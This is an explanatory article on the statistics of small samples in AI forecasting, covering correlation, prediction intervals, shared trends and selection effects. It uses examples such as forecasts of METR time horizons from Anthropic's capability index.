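# How far to trust correlations estimated from a few successive AI model releases

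## What a correlation over a few model releases can and cannot say

A correlation coefficient is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. People who forecast AI progress use these coefficients and the fitted lines that go with them to predict later outcomes, such as a company's revenue or the length of the jobs an AI system can finish, from something they can measure now, such as a test score. Each data point is a model, a trained system such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Only a few models a year advance the state of the art, and fewer still have a value for both quantities, so forecasters often work with between four and ten points.

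A forecast by the AI Futures Project, a group that predicts when AI will reach certain milestones, is a typical case. In August 2026 the group fitted a curve relating a capability score to the annualised revenue of the leading AI company, and reported that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points of the score. It then extended the curve to estimate when revenue would reach the level that its members associate with fully automated coding. The group said that the method leaves out other causes of revenue growth, such as the share of computing power used to serve customers and the profit margin on that service. The estimate also depends a good deal on a curve fitted to a small number of points.

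### The measures

A *release* is one model version that its developer has made public or reported, and it is usually one point on a scatter plot. Its capability is often measured by its score on the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Epoch requires at least four benchmark results per model and infers each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on several benchmarks. It chose an arbitrary scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch fits all models jointly, so new results slightly shift old scores. Neighbouring models can also be hard to tell apart. Epoch puts OpenAI's o1 at 142.7, with a 90% interval of 140.9 to 143.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released three months later, at 144.6, with an interval of 142.6 to 147.3.

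METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a *time horizon* for each model. It estimates how long each task in a collection takes a human expert, then has the model attempt the same tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve for each model, relating the chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve gives a 50% chance of success. It measures the human labour in a task, not how long the AI can work unattended. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, spanning about three and a half doublings for a single model. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but it calculates both from the same two-parameter curve, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

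*Coding uplift* is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers; an uplift of 2 means the same work takes half the time. Since a factor of 1 means no help, the AI Futures Project extrapolates uplift minus one. Uplift is the least reliable of the measures here. The project's evidence includes a METR study with estimates of 1.04 to 1.2 and an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026 with an average of 4. METR thinks its own estimates are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

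### Three claims from one scatter plot

Suppose a chart plots revenue against ECI for seven releases, and the points lie close to a rising line. Readers may conclude that capability and revenue rose together over these releases, that a capability score predicts revenue, or that capability drives revenue. These are different claims, and Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) explain in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* why the same evidence cannot support all three. They divide data analysis into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction, which means predicting how the world would look if something in it had been different.

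The claim that the two quantities rose together describes only the releases on the chart, so the number of points hardly matters. Measurement error aside, the chart is enough to show whether the claim is true.

According to Hernán and colleagues, prediction requires a large dataset of inputs and outputs, an algorithm that maps the inputs to the outputs, and a metric of how well the mapping performs. It requires no knowledge of causes once the analyst has chosen the inputs and outputs. A forecaster with seven releases has an algorithm, the straight line, but lacks a large dataset and usually computes the metric from the same seven points used to fit the line. The proper metric would come from an out-of-sample test, which checks the fitted relationship against data not used in the fit.

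A *driver* of a quantity is something whose change, with other causes held fixed, would change that quantity. One quantity can predict another well without driving it. Hernán and colleagues give the example of heart failure, where a previous hospital stay helps predict who will die, though nobody proposes to save lives by keeping patients out of hospital. They also say that no metric computed from the data can measure the accuracy of a causal estimate, because the estimate also depends on assumptions about what causes what, and those come from outside the data. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) likewise states that "high predictive accuracy does not identify a causal effect", and adds that an analyst may know a causal effect and still predict individual cases badly. A fit of 0.99 is therefore no better evidence of a driver than a fit of 0.8 if the reasons for believing in the driver are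 equally weak.

Adjusting for every available variable doesn't solve the problem either. Maternal smoking raises infant mortality, and low birth weight is associated with both. But if an analyst adjusts for birth weight, smoking appears to protect low-weight babies, because smoking is one cause of low birth weight. An analyst studying whether capability raises revenue would make the same mistake by adjusting for the number of users, if capability raises revenue by attracting users.

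A forecaster can predict from a correlation without knowing its cause as long as the conditions that produced the old points persist. But forecasts are often about a change in those conditions, and then the cause matters. For example, one reason the AI Futures Project gives for modelling revenue as a function of ECI, rather than simply of time, is that the model can then reflect a slowdown in data centre construction. This assumes that slower ECI growth would cause slower revenue growth, but the tenfold-per-15-points figure describes a period with no such slowdown.

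### Pearson's r, rank correlation and R²

The usual coefficient is Pearson's r. For each release, take the distance of each quantity from its own average and multiply the two distances; add up these products, and divide by the largest value that the sum could have, given how spread out the two quantities are:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Pearson's r is +1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one. It does not depend on the units, so Epoch's choice of 130 and 150 as reference values does not affect it. If the points lie on a curve, r falls short of ±1 even when the relationship is exact. For example, a quantity that doubles at each of six releases (2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64) has a correlation of only 0.91 with the release number. Taking logarithms raises r to 1, which is why analysts put time horizons and revenue on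 a logarithmic scale before computing it.

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, replaces each value with its rank (lowest, second lowest and so on) and then computes r on the ranks. It equals 1 whenever both quantities put the models in the same order, however uneven the gaps between values.

R² is the share of the variance in one quantity that the fitted line accounts for. With a single predictor and a straight line, it is the square of r, so a correlation of 0.9 gives an R² of 0.81. The line leaves 19% of the variance unaccounted for, but variance is in squared units, so the typical distance of the points from the line is still √0.19, or 44%, of their spread around the mean. Reports of such fits often say that the line "explains 81% of the variance", which only restates the R² and does not imply that one quantity causes the other.

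With only a few models, even a strong rank correlation can easily arise by chance. Five models can be ranked in 120 different orders, and only perfect agreement or perfect reversal between two rankings is significant at the conventional 5% level. If two neighbours swap places, ρ is 0.9, and unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, 8% of the time. Epoch AI compares benchmarks by rank correlation with as few as five models in common, and finds a median of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. For a single pair of benchmarks with five shared models, 0.73 would be weak evidence that the two are related. Epoch AI's conclusion that a common factor runs through the benchmarks is much better supported because it rests on many pairs that agree, though the pairs share models and so are not independent. Epoch AI also cautions that sparse data over a wide range of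 dates push these correlations up, since models from different years differ on almost any task.

### How uncertain r is

A coefficient from six points is an estimate of the correlation that a much larger set of similar points would show. The standard way to express its uncertainty is due to the statistician Ronald Fisher. It first stretches r onto a scale where the error is roughly normal and of constant size, through the function atanh(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]. The 95% interval on that scale is

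atanh(r) ± 1.96/√(n − 3)

where n is the number of points, and the inverse function, tanh, turns both ends back into correlations. Take r = 0.9 with six points. The value of atanh(0.9) is 1.47, and 1.96/√3 is 1.13, so the interval runs from 0.34 to 2.60 on the stretched scale and from about 0.33 to 0.99 as a correlation. With eight points it runs from 0.53 to 0.98. The first of these is nearly useless for deciding how strong a relationship is: a true correlation of 0.35 means that a line would account for 12% of the variance, and one of 0.98 means 96%. Even so it flatters the data somewhat. The stretched value comes out slightly too large in small samples, and *Underestimation of Pearson's product moment correlation statistic* describes a correction, with an extra term for ten points or fewer, that would lower the estimate.

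Many reports give a p-value instead. This is the probability of a correlation at least as far from zero as the observed one, if the true correlation were zero. The usual test, which *GeneNetTools* sets out for Pearson and partial correlations alike, converts r into t = r√(n − 2)/√(1 − r²) and compares that with Student's t distribution, the small-sample relative of the normal curve. For r = 0.9 and six points, t is 4.13 and p is about 0.015. Working backwards from p = 0.05 gives the smallest r that passes:

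| Points (n) | Smallest r with p below 0.05 | 95% interval if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | −0.45 to 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.33 to 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.53 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.62 to 0.98 |

With four releases, a correlation of 0.9 does not exclude a true correlation of zero, or even a moderately negative one. With six, a correlation must be at least 0.81 to be statistically significant, so if the true value is 0.5, every significant estimate exaggerates it by at least 0.3. A forecaster who reads only the correlations that someone chose to publish will see many such exaggerations. Failing the test does not show that a correlation is zero, because with so few points the test would miss most relationships of moderate strength.

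### How uncertain the next point is

Forecasters seldom want r for its own sake. They want the line, and the value that the line gives for a model that does not exist yet. The range in which such a new observation should fall with a stated probability is the *prediction interval*. For a straight line through n points it is

ŷ ± t · s · √[1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Σ(x − x̄)²]

Here ŷ is the line's height at the new position x₀, and s is the residual standard deviation, the typical vertical distance of the old points from the line. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. Under the root, the 1 represents the scatter of the new point itself, 1/n represents uncertainty in the line's height, and the fraction on the right represents uncertainty in its slope, which matters more the further x₀ is from the centre of the data.

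Suppose six evenly spaced releases are numbered 1 to 6 and the trend is extrapolated to the ninth, three steps ahead. The average position is 3.5, and the squared distances from it add up to 17.5. The ninth release is 5.5 steps from the average, so its squared distance divided by that total is 30.25/17.5, or 1.73. The square root of 1 + 0.17 + 1.73 is 1.70, and t for four degrees of freedom is 2.78, so the 95% prediction interval is about ±4.7 residual standard deviations. The common ±2 rule applies to large samples and to points inside the range of the data, and here it gives an interval less than half as wide as it should be. Even for the seventh release, one step ahead, the interval is ±3.8.

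If past time horizons scattered around their trend by 0.4 doublings, which is tight, the rule of ±2 would put the ninth release within a factor of 1.7 of the trend in either direction, while the correct interval allows a factor of 3.7. If the six values correlate at 0.9 with the release number, the line rises by about one residual standard deviation per release, and the lower end of the interval for the ninth release is roughly where the line stood at the fourth. A chart that shades only the uncertainty of the fitted line will show a narrower band, because it omits the 1 under the root, which accounts for the scatter of individual releases around the line. Neither kind of band allows for a bend in the trend beyond the data.

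### When one model decides the result

In a small sample, one release far from the others can produce a correlation by itself. If five models have capability scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and outcomes of 3, 2, 1, 2 and 3, r is 0. Adding a sixth with a score of 15 and an outcome of 12 raises r to 0.94, well past the threshold for six points. The rank correlation rises only to 0.44, because the sixth model ranks first on both measures no matter how far ahead it is.

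A single model can change the sign of a correlation. Ozaki (2026), in *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work*, tested whether larger models did better at tasks from a journal's editorial office, using models that run on a desktop machine. For checking figures, the correlation (r) between a model's size and its score was +0.41 over 11 models. That result depended on one 3.3-gigabyte model of an older generation, which found one of the five defects. Without it, r was −0.31, because the models with perfect scores were 17 to 38 gigabytes and the biggest ones did a little worse. Ozaki therefore reported rank correlations, which lay between −0.19 and +0.13 on every task. The Fisher intervals for r, which are rough for scores out of five, run from about −0.25 to 0.81 with the small model and from −0.79 to 0.40 without it, so neither value was distinguishable from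 zero.

Using ranks does not always help. In *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) put 236 expert-written questions on language and literature to 17 models and compared each model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, a common measure of size) with its average mark from human assessors. Over all 17, r was 0.56 (p = 0.019) and ρ was higher, at 0.68. But the three best performers were proprietary models whose developers do not disclose their sizes, so Foster and colleagues had to assign sizes to them. Among the 14 models with known sizes, no correlation between size and answer quality reached p = 0.05. Foster and colleagues accept that the pattern depends on including the three proprietary models and on the sizes assigned to them.

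Size may still matter to such questions. Dropping three models raises the threshold for r from 0.48 to 0.53 and removes the strongest performers from the comparison. The remaining 14 include a 671-billion-parameter model that came near the bottom and had not yet been through the later training that teaches a model to answer questions. It lowers the correlation, just as the proprietary models raise it. Recomputing r with each model left out in turn would expose a case like Ozaki's. It could easily miss this one, because the effect comes from three models together, and the analyst has to know something about them to think of removing them as a group.

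All the intervals and thresholds above also assume that the pairs of values are independent draws from the same distribution, as *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* states for Fisher's method. Successive releases don't meet this assumption, because each model builds on the one before it, often at the same company, and both quantities on the chart tend to rise over time whether or not they are connected. Six releases therefore usually carry less information than six independent points, and the true uncertainty is wider than these formulas give.

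## Why two rising quantities correlate even when unconnected

Take six evenly spaced releases and two invented quantities, both of which rise over time:

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quantity | 1 | 2 | 12 | 17 | 17 | 26 |
| Second quantity | 1 | 25 | 34 | 38 | 47 | 71 |

The two quantities have a correlation of 0.94, and the usual test gives a p-value of about 0.006, even though they are unconnected. Each is a straight line in time plus some departures from that line, and the two sets of departures have a correlation of exactly zero. The 0.94 comes entirely from the *shared trend*, the rise of both quantities over time.

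### The arithmetic of a shared trend

Call the two quantities x and y and the release date t, and put all three on a standard scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. A correlation is then simply the average product of two of them. Now fit a straight line in time to each quantity:

x = r_xt · t + u

y = r_yt · t + v

On this scale the slopes are the correlations with the date. The leftovers u and v are uncorrelated with t, because a least-squares line always leaves them so. Multiplying the two equations and averaging over the releases gives

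r_xy = r_xt · r_yt + average of u·v

since the average of t² is 1 and the mixed terms vanish. If the date is the only link between x and y, the average of u·v is zero apart from chance, and the correlation between the two is the product of their correlations with the date. Two quantities that each correlate 0.97 with time will therefore correlate about 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.94 with each other.

The same formula shows how little a real connection between x and y can change their correlation. With r_xt and r_yt both at 0.97, each leftover has a variance of 1 − 0.97², or 0.059, so the average of u·v must lie between −0.059 and +0.059. The correlation between x and y then lies between 0.88 and 1, whatever the connection. It would be 0.88 even if y always fell below its trend in proportion to how far x rose above its own.

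Suppose a forecaster finds r = 0.97 over eight releases and wonders whether x drives y or the two merely share a trend. On Fisher's stretched scale, the observed value is 2.09 and the value expected from a shared trend alone is 1.75. The standard error is 1/√5, or 0.45, so the two values are less than one standard error apart. Even if the driver hypothesis predicted exactly 0.97, the prediction most favorable to it, the observation would be only about 1.35 times as probable under that hypothesis as under a shared trend. A forecaster who initially considered the two explanations equally likely should then raise the probability that x drives y from 50% to 57%.

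The date is only a stand-in for whatever else grew over the period, such as spending on computing power or the number of people who have tried a chatbot. Some of these may well push up both quantities. More computing power, for example, helps a company train better models and serve more customers. The correlation then reflects a common cause, but it gives no reason to think that a better model would bring in more revenue if spending on computing power stayed flat.

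### Holding the date fixed

A forecaster who knows the release dates can compute the correlation that remains once the date is held fixed. This *partial correlation* is the correlation between the leftovers u and v, and it follows from the three ordinary correlations:

r_xy·t = (r_xy − r_xt · r_yt) / √[(1 − r_xt²)(1 − r_yt²)]

With all three correlations at 0.97, the numerator is 0.97 − 0.941, or 0.029, and the denominator is 0.059, so the partial correlation is 0.49. Fisher's interval also works for a partial correlation, but holding one variable fixed changes the standard error from 1/√(n − 3) to 1/√(n − 4). For eight releases that is 0.5, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.41 to 0.91. The p-value is about 0.26. It would fall below 0.05 only if the raw correlation between the two quantities exceeded 0.985, with the other two correlations still at 0.97.

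The partial correlation is also very sensitive to small errors in the correlations used to calculate it. If the raw correlation were 0.92 instead of 0.97, the partial correlation would be −0.35. Even with rounding as the only source of error, three correlations that a chart reports as 0.97 could each be anything from 0.965 to 0.975, so the partial correlation could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.64.

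Partial correlation, controlling for release number, removes only a straight-line trend. If two unconnected quantities both grow as the square of the release number over eight releases, each correlates 0.98 with that number and looks nearly straight on a chart. Their partial correlation is still exactly 1, because the same curve remains in both after the straight line is removed. If AI progress and AI revenue both accelerated at around the same time, some of their partial correlation probably comes from this effect.

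A partial correlation near zero doesn't refute the hypothesis that capability drives revenue either. If capability has followed a nearly straight line, removing the trend leaves very little variation with which to detect an effect. Eight releases are usually too few to settle the question.

### Nonsense correlations

Two unconnected series can also correlate when neither has a trend. In a *random walk*, each value is the previous value plus a new random increment, which is as likely to be negative as positive. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (Zhu and Xie, 2026) traces the study of such series to the statistician G. Udny Yule. In 1926, Yule showed that independent random walks often have large correlations, positive or negative, which he called "nonsense correlations". In 1974, Clive Granger and Paul Newbold described the corresponding problem in economic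 data as *spurious regression*, in which a line fitted between unconnected series passes the usual tests. Phillips showed in 1986 that more data do not solve this problem.

In 2017, Ernst, Shepp and Wyner calculated how much the correlation coefficient r varies between two independent random walks. For long walks, r has a variance of 0.2405, or a standard deviation of 0.49, and making the walks longer does not reduce it. For 100 independent pairs of observations, the standard deviation would be about 0.10 and would keep shrinking as the sample grew. Walks differ because each value contains all the earlier increments, so an early run of large upward steps raises every later value. A longer walk also has longer excursions. When rescaled to the same width, it is statistically like a short one, so the extra points add no independent evidence.

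Rank correlations between independent random walks are also unreliable, even though they ignore how far a series has wandered. Xie and Zhu proved this in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (November 2026). The standard deviation of Spearman's ρ settles at 0.47, only slightly below that of r. Kendall's τ compares the number of pairs of points that the two series put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. Its standard deviation settles at 0.33, on a different scale from ρ. In simulations with 2,000 steps, the conventional 5% tests for the two rank coefficients gave significant results for about 94% of independent pairs. At that length, the test for Spearman's ρ treats any value beyond ±0.044 as significant, but the cut-off would have to be about ±0.81 to be wrong only 5% of the time.

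Zhu and Xie reported a companion result the same month for distance correlation, which is zero only when two quantities are independent and so can detect curved relationships that r misses. In their simulations, it averaged about 0.5 between independent random walks at every length from 50 to 5,000 steps. Between the increments of the same walks, it fell from 0.24 to 0.03 over the same range of lengths. The usual permutation test also fails. It shuffles one series many times and counts how often a shuffled version correlates with the other series as strongly as the original does. Shuffling destroys the slow wandering that produced the correlation, so the original nearly always has the higher correlation, even though the walks are independent.

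These results apply to random walks with no upward trend. If the steps average more than zero, the trend grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random wandering grows only with the square root of that number, so the correlation between two such walks approaches 1. Capability scores and AI revenue are closer to this case. With eight points, r has a standard deviation of 0.38 even when the pairs are independent, so for a handful of releases random wandering is a smaller danger than the shared upward trend.

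Dependence between successive values does not cause this problem by itself. Ernst and Huang (2025), in *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation*, studied series in which each value is the previous value multiplied by a fixed fraction below one, plus fresh noise. Such series keep returning to their average, and the correlation between two independent ones settles towards zero, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of points. A series of AI models does not return to an average, because each developer starts from what the last model could do.

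### Correlating changes instead of levels

The standard remedy is to correlate the changes from one release to the next instead of the values themselves. When releases are evenly spaced, a straight-line trend adds the same amount to every change, and adding a constant does not affect a correlation. In the table above, the first quantity changes by 1, 10, 5, 0 and 9, and the second by 24, 9, 4, 9 and 24. The correlation between these changes is exactly zero, while the correlation between the values is 0.94. Xie and Zhu found that as random walks grew longer, correlations between their increments shrank towards zero, while correlations between their values stayed widely spread.

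Releases are not evenly spaced, so the shared trend can still make the changes between them correlate. If one gap lasts two months and the next eight, both quantities will usually change more over the longer gap, even if they are unconnected. Dividing each change by the number of months it covers removes this effect, but it also magnifies the measurement error in changes over short gaps.

Measurement error is the greater problem with correlating changes between releases. A change contains the errors of two scores, so its error variance is twice that of a single score, and taking changes removes the long rise, which was most of the signal. For example, the gap between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Epoch Capabilities Index is smaller than the width of either model's interval. Suppose the true changes in two quantities are perfectly correlated, and that both the true changes and the error in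 each measured level have a standard deviation of one unit. Each measured change then has a variance of 3, of which only 1 is signal, and the expected correlation is about 0.33. Eight releases give seven changes, for which r must reach 0.75 to be significant, so most studies of this size would miss the relationship even though it is perfect.

A better model might raise revenue within weeks, or only after businesses have spent a year building products on it. Levels that rise steadily will correlate at almost any lag, but detecting a relationship between their changes requires the right lag. Each release of lag removes another data point. Trying several lags and keeping the best raises the chance of a false positive, which is 14% for three independent tests at the 5% level.

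In *Tests of independence for pairs of paths of non-stationary Gaussian processes*, Ernst, Viens and Yan (2025) raise a more basic objection to correlating increments. They accept that the method works for ordinary random walks, whose increments are independent, but it may not work for series with long memory, whose increments remain strongly correlated over time. They also argue that increments discard the large-scale shape of a series, leaving the analyst to rely on its short-term behaviour, which is easier to model wrongly. A slow connection between capability and revenue could well be visible in the levels but lost in the increments. The paper's own test uses the whole path, but it depends on observing that path at finer and finer intervals, which is impossible with eight releases.

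Correlating changes is therefore a useful check. A strong correlation between changes is considerably better evidence of a connection than a strong correlation between levels, but a weak correlation from seven noisy changes is very little evidence either way.

### Releases that share their origins

Models from one company usually have more in common than similar release dates. A new version may start from the same base model (the network after its first, general round of training) as the previous one or reuse much of the same data, and largely the same staff will have made the decisions about both versions.

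Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured the correlation between related models' right and wrong answers, question by question. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the correlation averaged 0.778 for models in one organisation's version series and 0.475 for models built on different bases. The first figure comes from 21 pairs in 14 families, in a 2025 dataset of models that are now old. The correlation was about 0.90 for checkpoints from a single controlled training experiment, and 0.44 to 0.65 for base models paired with their instruction-tuned versions (retrained to follow requests). The lower end of that range is below the average for models built on different bases, so a common base does not by itself make two models answer alike.

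If a benchmark happens to suit one model family, it will tend to raise every member's score, so six releases from one company are not six independent readings of how capability relates to anything else. How far they are from independent depends on the score. In one family of small models that Yang and Chen trained themselves, the correlation was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions. For an overall score that weighted two benchmarks equally, it was 0.46, because the smaller benchmark, on which the models differed more, contributed most of the random variation. It rose to 0.92 when they treated whole subjects, instead of single questions, as the random sample. So no single figure for family resemblance can be used to convert six related releases into an equivalent number of independent ones.

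Dependence between data points does not always make a correlation less reliable. Bhattacharya, Mukherjee and Ogburn (2024), in *Nonsense Associations in Markov Random Fields with Pairwise Dependence*, extended Yule's problem from time to networks, where each point resembles its neighbours. Such dependence can arise from family structure in genetics and within cultures in anthropology. The spread of r between two unconnected quantities was wider than the standard formula gives when each point was tied only to a few neighbours on a grid, but it matched the formula when every point was tied equally to every other. They also showed that ordinary regression can remain valid when only one of the two quantities has this kind of dependence.

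Each AI model release resembles its predecessor and its siblings much more than it resembles a rival's model. Both quantities on the chart are often similar within a company's model family, because a company that keeps its engineers from one release to the next also keeps its customers. The usual confidence intervals are therefore probably too narrow, and eight points are too few to calculate by how much.

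### Keeping only the record-setters

Many charts of AI progress show a *frontier-only series*, which keeps only the models that set a new record. Anthropic, for instance, fits the trend line of its capability index to such a series. This selection guarantees a rise. Suppose eight models appear in order with scores of 5, 3, 7, 2, 6, 8, 1 and 4. The rank correlation between score and date is −0.12 over all eight models, but 1 over the three record-setters, which scored 5, 7 and 8. It would be 1 for any set of scores that produced at least two records. Even with no progress, ten models whose scores fell in random order would include about three record-setters on average (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/10).

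Pearson's r with time can vary, but for six record-setters at equal intervals it cannot fall below 0.65, however uneven the improvements. If a second quantity rises from each record to the next, as the revenue of a fast-growing company usually does, the rank correlation between the two quantities is also 1. A standard test on five such releases would give a p-value of 0.017. That figure assumes that all 120 orders were possible, but only one was, because the releases were selected as record-setters and revenue grew between them.

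Selection also favours lucky scores. If two models are equally good, the one that happens to score higher is more likely to set a record, and the next model must then beat an inflated score. Developers may also have selected among their models before publishing anything. Yang and Chen cite an earlier investigation which found that Meta had tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public comparison platform and released the best. Choosing this way inflates the published score more when the variants differ more in their random errors.

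A frontier-only series is still the right one for some questions, such as how capable the best available model will be next year. The steepness of the frontier and the regularity of its steps are real findings, but the mere fact that it rises over time is not, nor is its rank correlation with another rising quantity.

### When the choice of models changes the sign

Selection can reverse a correlation as well as strengthen it. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) compared two benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models: MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning. The rank correlation between the two was about +0.5 across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard. In a subset of 188 models with published scores for each part of every benchmark, it was −0.635, with a 95% interval from −0.714 to −0.540. All 15 pairs of benchmarks on the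 leaderboard correlate positively over the full set, but six correlate negatively in the subset, with intervals that exclude zero.

The interval is narrow because 188 is a large sample for this field. It describes how much the result would vary among models chosen in the same way, but it doesn't account for bias in how they were chosen. Well-known models make up a larger share of the subset than of the full leaderboard.

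Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the mix of model sizes. Across a wide range of sizes, bigger models tend to do better on both benchmarks, which produces a positive correlation that similar-sized models would lack. But size seems to be at most part of the explanation. With size held fixed, the correlation is still +0.32 across the 3,502 leaderboard models whose size they could determine, and still −0.625 in the subset. If size accounted for the difference in sign, controlling for it should have made the two correlations similar. They acknowledge that something else, perhaps selection or style of training, must be affecting the subset. Models may become well known by excelling at one kind of task or the other. Among models chosen for being well known, a weakness in mathematics would then tend to go with a strength elsewhere, even if the two abilities rise together in general.

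Some correlations hold across different sets of models. The correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro, two other benchmarks on the same leaderboard, was between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven subsets of models that Sha and Zhao tried. They could check this because they had thousands of models, whereas eight frontier releases are too few to divide into subsets.

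## Predicting task length from a capability score: a near-perfect fit and its test

In April 2026 Anthropic began publishing the *Anthropic ECI* (AECI), its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI adds the company's internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public index. The first scores appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. METR had not yet published a time horizon for that model or for Claude Opus 4.7, which followed within days. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by the statistical consultant abstatisticalconsulting, used the new scores to forecast both.

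Anthropic had shown the scores only as points on a chart, so the consultant read the values off it and fitted straight lines relating the logarithm of METR's time horizon to the AECI. The line for the 50% horizon had an R² above 0.99. The relationship with the 80% horizon was looser but still clear. Extending the lines to the new models gave Mythos Preview a horizon of 40.3 hours at 50% and 5.5 hours at 80%, and Opus 4.7 a horizon of 18.8 hours at 50% and 2.6 hours at 80%.

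### How much an R² of 0.99 promises

The post's text doesn't give the number of models in the fit, but there were probably about eight. Donahue (2026) made a similar forecast in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. His table of models with METR time horizons includes eight from Anthropic, from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6.

If those were the eight, we can calculate the prediction interval from METR's figures. Their 50% horizons run from 4 minutes to 12 hours, or about seven and a half doublings. With an R² of 0.99, the residual standard deviation is 0.27 doublings. Mythos Preview lies well beyond the other points, so the square root in the prediction interval formula is 1.35, and t for six degrees of freedom is 2.45. This gives an interval of ±0.88 doublings, or roughly 22 to 74 hours. That is narrow for a forecast of this kind, but a reader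 who sees "40.3 hours" and "R² above 0.99" would probably expect a much narrower one.

The shared trend accounts for most of the fit. A line fitted only to the release dates of the same eight models has an R² of 0.98, which makes the AECI's R² of above 0.99 much less impressive. The AECI may well still add something, since it leaves less than 1% of the variance unexplained, while release dates leave about 2%.

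The line also depends heavily on its highest point, Opus 4.6. METR's 95% interval for that model runs from about 5 to 66 hours. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, would lower the model's 50% horizon by 40%, though its high scores on those tasks seem legitimate. Lowering the point by 40% would reduce the forecast for Mythos Preview from 40 hours to about 30.

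### What METR measured

In May 2026 METR published a result for an early version of Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the 50% horizon as at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more, and the longest takes 30, so METR could reach a horizon of 40 hours only by extending its fitted curve past its longest task. The interval contains the 50% forecast of 40.3 hours, but it also contains forecasts less than half as large, so the measurement can't test that forecast.

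In the original post, the consultant had warned readers not to expect a measured 50% horizon as high as the forecast, and had named the 80% horizon as the figure to check. METR estimated the 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, against a forecast of 5.5 hours. The forecast was too high by a factor of 1.8, or 0.8 of a doubling.

A miss of that size is compatible with the fit. Even if the 80% line had also had an R² of 0.99, its prediction interval would have been about ±0.86 doublings, and the actual fit was looser. But predicting from release dates alone was no less accurate. A line through the eight models' 80% horizons against their release dates gives 2.2 hours for 7 April, when Anthropic announced the model (half a doubling too low), and 1.9 hours for mid-March, when METR was testing the early version (0.7 of a doubling too low). The prediction from the AECI was correct that Mythos Preview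 would be above this trend, but it was too high. A single observation cannot establish which method is better.

In *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, the consultant abstatisticalconsulting later suggested that the prediction missed because METR had tested a version from February or March, while the AECI described the version launched in April. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a substantial gap between the two versions on some of its cybersecurity tests, so a gap in software engineering is plausible too. This explanation may be right, but it came after the result, and it leaves the fit untested until METR measures the launch version.

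The same post revised its forecasts after Anthropic published slightly different AECI values with Opus 4.8, apparently because the company had cut the set of evaluations from 25 to 11. Refitting the line lowered the forecasts for Mythos Preview to 33.8 hours at 50% and 4.6 hours at 80%, and those for Opus 4.7 to 15.4 and 2.2 hours. The new 80% figure for Mythos Preview is closer to METR's, but METR's result was already public, so the new figure can't count as a forecast. The revision is more useful for showing how fragile the AECI values are, since a different choice of benchmarks moved the forecast by a quarter of a doubling even though the model hadn't changed.

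There was no such check for Opus 4.7. METR's time horizons page, whose latest update is dated 8 May 2026, lists it among recent models without a time horizon.

### Forecasts of 16 and 87 hours for the same model

Another forecaster put the 50% horizon of Mythos Preview at 87 hours, also by assuming that time horizons rise in step with Anthropic's index. Anthropic had estimated that its index rose 4.28 times as fast after Opus 4.6 as before it, so the forecaster counted the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview as 8.6 months of ordinary progress. If the horizon doubles every three months of ordinary progress, that is about 2.86 doublings, which raises Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon to 87 hours.

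The same forecaster had read the two models' scores off Anthropic's charts as about 7 or 8 points apart, but 4.28 times the old rate of 15.7 points a year gives about 11 points in two months. With four doublings a year, the old rate implies 3.9 points per doubling. At that ratio, a gap of 7 or 8 points gives 41 to 49 hours, close to the consultant's figure. Most of the difference between the 40-hour and 87-hour estimates therefore comes from using a fitted slope instead of the gap between the two scores.

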